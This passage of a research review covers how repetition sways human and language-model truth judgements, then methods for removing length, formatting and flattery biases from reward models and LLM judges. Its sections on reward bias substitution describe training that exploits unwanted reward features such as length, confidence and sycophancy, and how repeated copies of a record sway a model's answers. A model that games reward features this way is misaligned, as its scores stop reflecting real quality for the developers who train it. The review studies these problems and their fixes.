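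Tags should stop helping once people forget them. Ye and colleagues report that the protection fades after about two days, and Bell and colleagues cite an experiment in which the repetition effect had returned after a week. People may also repeat their first rating to be consistent, and that tendency would fade in the same way.

A warning given after people have read the statements is less likely to reduce the effect, because the repeated statements are already easier to process and people cannot tell how much of that ease comes from repetition. A general warning also doesn't identify which statements are false. Suppose people rate repeated statements at 4.2 on average and new ones at 3.7, and a warning lowers every rating by half a point. The averages fall to 3.7 and 3.2, but the gap between them is still half a point.

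Memory can also stay biased toward repeated items after a warning. In an experiment in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, people recalled 12.6% of repeated items and 6.4% of unrepeated ones. With a blatant warning about repetition, the figures were 11.3% and 5.4%.

An earlier truth rating can affect a language model's final answer only if the rating stays in the prompt. A rating that stays there will not fade over a week, even if it is mistaken.

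The position of a warning could still matter. A standard language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a warning can affect only what comes after it. A warning at the start of the prompt can change how the model processes every document that follows. Nobody seems to have compared warnings at the start and end of the prompt in a test of repetition bias.

### General warnings and specific corrections

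Findings differ on how much warnings help. Mattavelli and colleagues report that when Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told participants about the truth effect and encouraged them to resist it, the effect became smaller but remained significant. According to Ye and colleagues, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) varied the timing of warnings and found that they reduced the effect only when people got them at exposure.

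Many researchers warn participants that some statements will be false. If such warnings reduce the effect of repetition, these experiments underestimate how strongly it affects people who get no warning. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites work by Jalbert in which the effect was much larger when participants did not know how many statements were true and how many were false.

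The meta-analysis does not confirm that early warnings help. The average effect size was 0.34 with a warning at exposure and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for other study features. The average was 0.38 with a warning at the test and 0.37 without one. Ye and colleagues suggest that a warning may add little when participants already have to rate truth at exposure. Comparisons between studies can also miss a benefit that appears when a single study assigns warnings at random.

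Information about particular statements reduces the repetition effect much more than a general warning does. The table shows the average repetition effect for different kinds of cue that a statement was false. A negative value means people rated repeated statements as *less* true than new ones.

| Cue that a statement is false | Effect size (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "disputed" | 0.04 | 5 |
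| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Correction straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Correction after all the statements | −1.12 | 7 |

The numbers are small, but late corrections seem to work at least as well as immediate ones, so timing alone cannot explain why late warnings are weak. A late message can help if it identifies which claims are false.

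Motivation alone does not seem to be enough. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two experiments that offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no difference, even in the second experiment, where the researchers repeatedly reminded participants about it.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test of corrections on a model, in which a prompt would repeat a claim several times and mark it as false once, though researchers have tested general warnings.

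### Telling a model to ignore repetition

In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, 13 models favoured a social media user's version of a fact over a government agency's when the user's table appeared twice. The researchers then added two sentences to the instructions at the start of the prompt. The first was an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and the second was "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

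Prompting the models to consider the sources and disregard repetition weakened the repetition bias, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to the order of preference it had shown without repetition. Leaving out the instruction to disregard repetition made the prompt only slightly less effective, so most of the benefit came from telling the models to consider the sources.

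In their work on record grouping, Liu and colleagues tested a more explicit rule. Four small models answered "yes" or "no" on 101 debated claims and 138 contested questions from the web, using records that supported each side. In one condition, a record appeared four times instead of once. In another, the prompt also labeled which records were copies and said that records with the same label count only once. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the extra copies increased the share of answers on their side and how much of that increase the rule removed.

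| Model | Claims: increase from copies | Claims: removed by rule | Questions: increase from copies | Questions: removed by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8 | −3.5 | 31.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 5.7 | 34.1 | −4.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.1 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.0 | 10.6 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The rule removed at most about a quarter of the effect, and a negative figure means the copies had more influence with the rule than without it. One reason may be that small models are bad at working out which records belong together. In a related test, the prompt showed each record's origin, and the models had to judge whether two records shared the same one. Qwen3-8B was right 59% of the time, and two other models were right 54% and 50% of the time.

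Larger models followed such a rule in Shao and colleagues' artificial problems, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would also follow it with ordinary documents.

Research on other biases also suggests that whether a warning works depends on the task. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues gave three models general instructions against bias. The instructions improved the score for "response biases", such as picking the first option in a survey question, by 40.5%. They lowered accuracy by 1.1% for "information processing biases", which is where the paper places illusory truth, and by 4.4% for biases in judging probabilities. None of these tests repeated a claim, so the results are only indirect evidence about repetition.

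### Relevant knowledge

Fazio and colleagues showed that knowledge alone does not make people immune to repetition. But people who know the answer can use it if something prompts them to. Mattavelli and colleagues describe a study by Calvillo and Harris in which people read headlines they knew enough to judge. Repetition raised truth ratings when the headlines had first appeared as statements, but not as questions. Mattavelli and colleagues' own experiments used largely unknown claims, and there questions usually weakened the effect without eliminating it.

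An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that models differ widely in how they use the information they have. They gave three models 47 factual questions, each with two independent records supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Showing the wrong record eight times instead of once lowered accuracy by 27.0 percentage points in Phi-4-mini, 4.4 in Qwen3-4B and 1.4 in Qwen3-8B, where the drop was not significant.

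Copies influenced the two Qwen models far more on contested questions, which often had no settled answer, than on questions of fact. Knowledge may have protected them on the questions of fact, although the two correct records could also have helped. By contrast, copies affected Phi-4-mini more on questions of fact, and a rule against counting copies lowered its accuracy by another 7 points.

Neither experiment on models prompted the models to use their knowledge before they saw the repeated claim. A simple way to do this is to ask the model to answer the question from memory, then show it the documents and ask again. Li and colleagues did collect an answer before showing any evidence, but to find out what the model knew, not to test whether answering first reduces the effect of repetition.

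### Pointing out where the ease comes from

If people mistake a feeling for a sign of truth, giving them another explanation for the feeling should make them rely on it less. *Is it all about the feeling?* reports an experiment that gave some participants another explanation for changes in how they felt. Repetition raised their truth ratings significantly less than it raised the other participants'. The paper presents this as strong evidence that feelings contribute to the repetition effect.

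The explanation in that experiment concerned participants' mood or emotional state, not how easily they could read a sentence. The closest instruction about ease itself is probably Nadarevic and Aßfalg's warning about the truth effect, which tells people that repetition can make a claim seem true. It also gives them a reason to be more careful, so the experiment cannot show whether people discounted the ease or just thought harder. (Making text harder to read, which should remove the ease altogether, has not made people reason better.)

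Nobody seems to have tried discounting as a remedy for the repetition effect in models. The nearest attempt is a prompt in *CogBias* that explains that some events are easier to recall because they are vivid or recent, and that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to how common they are. Huang and colleagues used this prompt to look for a difference in the models' internal activity, not to test whether the advice worked.

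The comparison prompt was supposed to encourage reliance on ease of recall, but it said that vivid events often feel more frequent than they really are, which is also a reason to distrust that feeling. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how a model would respond to being told to discount ease of recall.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases directly by subtracting the difference they had found from the models' internal activity as the models ran. For the information processing group, this reduced the share of biased answers by 28.4%, averaged over a Llama and a Qwen model. On 25 other tests, the Llama model's scores barely changed, but the Qwen model's fell by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

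However, subtracting a random pattern of activity reduced bias almost as much. The patterns the researchers found did only 1.6% better, so it is doubtful that they isolated a cause of the bias. The researchers did not test the method on repeated claims.

A model may not have a feeling to discount, so a more useful version of the remedy might be to explain the repetition itself, for example by telling the model that a search program returned the same article five times by mistake.

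### Retraining a model to ignore repeats

Because their prompts did not fully work, Schuster and colleagues retrained one of their smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They trained a copy of the model to imitate the answers of the unchanged original. In some training problems each table appeared once, and in others one table appeared twice. In both cases, the target was the original's answer to the version without repetition.

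The training reduced this penalty:

penalty = 0.2 × D(original, no repeat; new, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original, no repeat; new, repeat)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first part preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

Suppose the original model gives the government's version a probability of 70% when each table appears once, but 30% when the rival table appears twice. At the start of training, the two copies of the model are identical, so the first part of the penalty is zero. The second part is 0.8 × 0.34, or about 0.27. The penalty falls to zero if the new model gives the government's version 70% in both cases.

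The researchers trained 16 million added weights on 1,500 problems, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. A short final stage used only the first part of the penalty. The training problems involved newspapers and private individuals, while the test problems involved government agencies and social media users, so the model could not succeed just by learning which kinds of source to prefer.

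The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs. The first two columns give the shift in preference caused by repetition, and the last two give the preference for the government's version without repetition.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition before | After | Preference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or no named source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
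| Government or social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Retraining reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government over an unnamed source, and its preference for the government over social media users grew.

The figures after training come from a model that was also given the prompt about source credibility, so the improvement is not due to retraining alone. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on only one small model and one kind of problem, and they do not know whether it works on ordinary text.

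### Grouping records before the model reads them

Another approach is to change the model's input instead of the model. Liu and colleagues propose a program that groups retrieved records by origin, then deletes exact copies within each group and combines any passages that add something. The model receives one record per group, so four copies of an article produce the same prompt as one copy and cannot trigger the model's repetition bias.

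The method depends on correct grouping. To measure the effect of grouping mistakes, Liu and colleagues divided the same words into records in different ways. Splitting one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

Part of this effect was due to the extra headings and labels that come with more records. When both versions had the same number of headings and the same length, the differences shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and four of the 16 were no longer statistically significant, but dividing up the text still had an effect in most cases.

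Identical copies are easy to find, but rewritten ones are harder. Liu and colleagues wrote four records in different genres from the same invented marketing brief and tested whether programs could group them. A search for identical text and a method that compares short runs of words both missed every group. A program that compares sentences by meaning found them all, but the records were built from simple templates, so real campaigns would probably be harder to detect.

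No program can always identify a text's origin from its wording alone. Two reporters might independently write the same short sentence about a football result, or one might copy it from the other. The wording would be the same either way, but only the independent reports would count as separate evidence. A program that groups texts by origin therefore sometimes needs other information, such as publication records.

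Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have solved their artificial problem, but that doing so without regard to the source would be a mistake in a real system. Grouping also causes errors when reports are partly independent, as many are in Shao and colleagues' problems. Treating them as one group discards real evidence, and treating them as separate groups counts some evidence twice.

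## Removing presentation bias from reward models and judges

Developers can correct a biased reward model by changing its training data, editing its internal activity or adjusting its scores afterwards. Most of these corrections reduce the bias they target, but many make the model worse at something else. A correction can also look successful on a fixed set of answers and then fail when developers use the scores to train a language model.

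### Marking embellished answers as worse

A reward model can learn to reward a feature that appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds pairs with the opposite pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, and left the chosen answer as the preferred one. They then mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data close to real conversations, and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined data.

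The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the embellished answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

Nearly all the improvement in agreement came from two of the five features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so they had no excess preference to remove. Because the embellished answer loses in every added pair, a model can fit these pairs by penalizing the feature, although ignoring it would have been enough.

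### Changing the quality of answers instead

Counterfactual augmentation works only for features that developers have thought of. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the qualities that should matter for each question, such as accuracy and relevance, so developers don't need to list the unwanted features. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

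A second set of pairs teaches the reward model what to ignore. The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither answers it, and label the pair a tie. The training penalty for a tie is

penalty = −½ × [ln P + ln(1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the first answer. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when one answer leads by a point. If one of the two answers is longer or has more bold text, the reward model learns that this alone earns nothing.

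The method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% with ordinary training to 85.5%. Accuracy rose most on safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%, and fell by one percentage point on easy chat questions. On hard chat questions, it rose from 58.9% to 65.8%, but an older augmentation method reached 69.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested changes that don't affect an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of their model that compares answers in pairs did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 such changes, even though it wasn't trained on them. They then used the method to select the best of 32 answers. GPT-4 preferred the method's selections in 45% of cases and an ordinary reward model's in 22%, and the rest were ties. This last result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 has stylistic preferences of its own.

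### Reweighting the existing data

*Patterning* changes how much each existing pair counts in training, without adding new pairs. Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs in the usual way. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights and recorded each copy's errors on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard comparisons in RM-Bench. If copies that fit a training pair better tend to do worse on the hard comparisons, training on that pair probably makes the model reward style.

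The researchers chose a target, which was to do better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, and solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should produce it. Each pair's weight is

weight = 1 + α × s

where s measures how well the pair's influence matches the target and α sets the strength of the correction. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

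The correction raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, but lowered accuracy on easy ones by 14.0 points, so the overall score barely changed. Part of that drop is not a real loss, because style had been helping the model get easy comparisons right. On chat questions, accuracy ended at 65.5% for easy comparisons and 65.9% for hard ones, about what we would expect if style no longer mattered. On programming questions, the correction had almost no effect.

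The correction also reduced accuracy on easy comparisons from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety questions where the right answer helps and the wrong one refuses. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. These pairs teach a reward model to prefer helping to refusing, but they also look like evidence that longer answers are better.

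A finer target, with separate goals for each subject, raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by only 5.6. However, it also lowered the score on a separate test, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first target. Neither test was wholly independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and as the main measure of success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

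The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced style bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, and partly in a Llama model.

### Subtracting a direction from the model's activity

Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in a reward model's internal values, or activations, that corresponds to a bias. For length, they averaged the activations for long correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, then took the difference. For hedging, they compared the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". They scaled each difference to a length of 1 and called it a probe, p. To correct the score of a new answer, they changed its activations h to

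h′ = h − α (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the activations extend along the probe's direction, and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. This correction is called a *null-space projection*. To remove several biases at once, the researchers made the probes perpendicular to one another and then subtracted each component.

In an invented example with only two activations, let p be (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has activations (2, 1), and a longer version has (3.8, 3.4). Their projections p · h are 2 and 5. Subtracting 2p from the first and 5p from the second gives (0.8, −0.6) both times, so the two answers get the same score. Any other difference, such as in correctness, would remain unless it also lay along p.

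The method corrected for length, hedging and, in three of the five reward models, the order of the options. It corrected length bias in both directions. The older DeBERTa model had favoured long answers, and the correlation between its scores and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Skywork-Llama-8B had penalised long correct solutions, and its correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. After the correction for hedging, models still scored direct wording higher when they could identify the right answer, and scored a hedge higher when they could not.

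Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, when the researchers removed all three biases. However, their statistical test only ruled out a loss of five points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

Too strong a correction can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label each model preferred matched the answer's correctness. Full-strength correction raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B. In Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences were already informative, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, but half-strength correction left it unchanged.

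This approach worked poorly on two biases. When the researchers reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions, they also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses, apparently because the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals. They also describe the preference for particular models' styles as hard to remove, because style is difficult to separate from content.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a finer edit using a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one thing, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. They used 500 matched pairs to find the ten features that responded most consistently to Markdown, then set those features to zero and rebuilt the activations. Across six Llama-based reward models, hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points and easy accuracy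 fell by 5.1.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the activations at several layers, using the same amount for every answer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. This does not contradict the results from Fein and colleagues, who changed only the last layer and removed as much of the direction as each answer contained.

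### Correcting scores afterwards

The simplest correction subtracts points for length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, so an answer 500 characters longer than its rival must score more than 0.5 points higher before the penalty to win. They also tested a regression method by Zeyu Huang and others, which estimates the part of each score that length alone would predict and subtracts it. For reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, *CoLD* (2025) combines a fixed length penalty with a learned estimate of the effect of wordy style.

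Shinoda and colleagues' method edits the model while it scores an answer. They found neurons whose activity correlated with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They then set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity. In effect, the model scores every answer as if it had a typical amount of each feature.

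The table compares the corrections on RM-Bench. The last three rows are for the reward model FsfairX, and the first two are for other reward models.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, first target | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Suppressing ten features (six-model average) | 88.1% → 83.0% | 74.2% → 73.1% | 46.2% → 53.5% |
| Length penalty | 88.4% → 82.4% | 75.7% → 77.1% | 49.8% → 59.6% |
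| Length regression | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Editing neurons | 88.4% → 89.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 49.8% → 49.0% |

In FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues' method avoided the usual trade-off largely because it changed very little, editing only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. They present the method as free of the trade-off, but when they edited 21,000 neurons in a second model, hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points and easy accuracy fell by 0.5. The regression overcorrected. It left FsfairX much more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one, which means it had replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

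The neuron method looked better when the researchers used the second model's scores to train a Llama model. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to its own 50.1% of the time, compared with 47.5% without a correction and 40.2% with the length penalty. On a version of the measure that adjusts for length, the penalty did better, with 44.5% against 41.9% for the neuron method. Which correction is better therefore depends on whether the extra length was useful.

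### Correcting LLM judges

Developers can try to reduce an LLM judge's presentation bias by changing its prompt. *Judging the Judges* tested this on 50 answers, each written in both Markdown and plain prose. An unbiased judge should declare a tie between the two versions. Style bias was the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced this bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4.

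A second prompt combined this analysis with scores on five criteria, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. On ordinary answers, this setup raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain of any judge, but Claude's style bias rose to 0.73. Since a judge can agree with people more often while becoming more biased about style, developers need to measure agreement and style bias separately.

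Yin and colleagues describe a two-step alternative. The judge or a separate model critiques the first verdict for signs of bias, and the judge then decides again. Developers can also retrain the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) proposes training on pairs that deliberately vary irrelevant features, so that the judge learns to distinguish those features from quality.

The same paper shows why counting changed verdicts can mislead. Adding irrelevant features changed 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts to wrong ones, but also changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy over 4,504 pairs fell by only about two percentage points. A judge whose verdicts often change may be unstable as well as biased, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

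### Bias substitution

The main objection to all these methods is that removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Unwanted features such as length, confidence and flattery correlate with quality and with one another. If a correction stops a language model from using one of them to raise its score, training still favors higher scores, and another unwanted feature may be the easiest remaining way to get them.

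A length penalty meant only to discourage padding could also discourage hedging. A hedge adds about ten words, so the penalty lowers the score of a response that includes one. Reward models already tend to penalise hedges, and the length penalty strengthens that tendency.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Skywork-Llama-8B and a small Llama model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times.

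| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, nor did the tendency to give in to users.

The experiment is clear evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the harm came through substitution. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may instead have left the model less room to work out the facts. Skywork-Llama-8B also already penalised long correct solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues, so it may not have needed a further length penalty.

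Lamparth and colleagues also retested the regression method on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. On mathematics problems, selection with one corrected model was 3.6 points less accurate than with the original model.

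Other evidence shows only that the conditions for substitution exist. Among 14,375 responses to people asking whether they had behaved badly, those that endorsed the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement with the user, although the training experiment found no such effect.

### Testing for substitution

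Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every test score is identical. Only the language model that developers will train differs, and that is enough to produce a different outcome in each case:

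| | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to select answers or train a language model with the reward model, before and after the correction, and compare the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a best-of-n test or a short training run with at least two language models. Developers should report correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction targeted only one of them.

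Researchers should also report whether the correction changed the spread of the scores. In the training formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A correction that shrinks all the scores therefore weakens training, which can reduce a bias without changing how the reward model ranks responses.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none reported everything needed to confirm success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these five tested the projection method, although that method improved quality with four of five reward models. Twelve others reported better quality after selection or training but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after selection or training.

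These tests are still needed when several biases are corrected together, because training can exploit a feature that nobody measured. A good result shows only that training did not switch from exploiting one measured feature to exploiting another.

### Overcorrection and the value of good presentation

A correction goes too far when it penalises a feature that deserved some credit. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes how this can happen by accident. The developers generated several solutions to each problem and gave a reward of 0 to wrong ones, 1 to correct ones no longer than the median, and 0.5 to longer correct ones. Training then made solutions with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

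Suppose that 12 of 16 solutions are correct, six of them short and six long, and that a short correct solution earns a reward of 1, a long correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 16, or about 0.56, so every long correct solution is below average and training discourages it. With these rewards and an even split between short and long correct solutions, this happens whenever more than two-thirds of the solutions are correct. The model therefore learns to stop showing its work from the problems it handles best. The proposed fix is never to discourage a correct solution, so training still encourages the short ones but neither encourages nor discourages the long ones.

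Overcorrection is harder to define for layout because some of layout's benefit is real. People like structured answers too, so a reward model with no preference for structure would agree with them less. But in *Judging the Judges*, two people chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time across 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Both human samples are small, and how much a reward model should favor structure probably depends on the question, since a list helps with a recipe more than with an argument.

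A reasonable aim is to let presentation decide between answers of similar quality but not make up for a serious error. In the invented reward model from earlier, a wrong answer with three presentation features worth 0.4 points each outscored a plain correct answer worth 1.0. If each feature were worth 0.1 instead, the plain correct answer would lead by 0.7 points and win 67% of the time. Between two correct answers, one with all three features would still beat a plain one 57% of the time.

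To reflect this aim, developers can label the added matched pairs with people's actual choices, rather than marking the embellished answer as worse or calling the pair a tie. The model can then keep a preference for embellishment as strong as the one people show when the content is the same. A judge that only checks facts doesn't need this preference.
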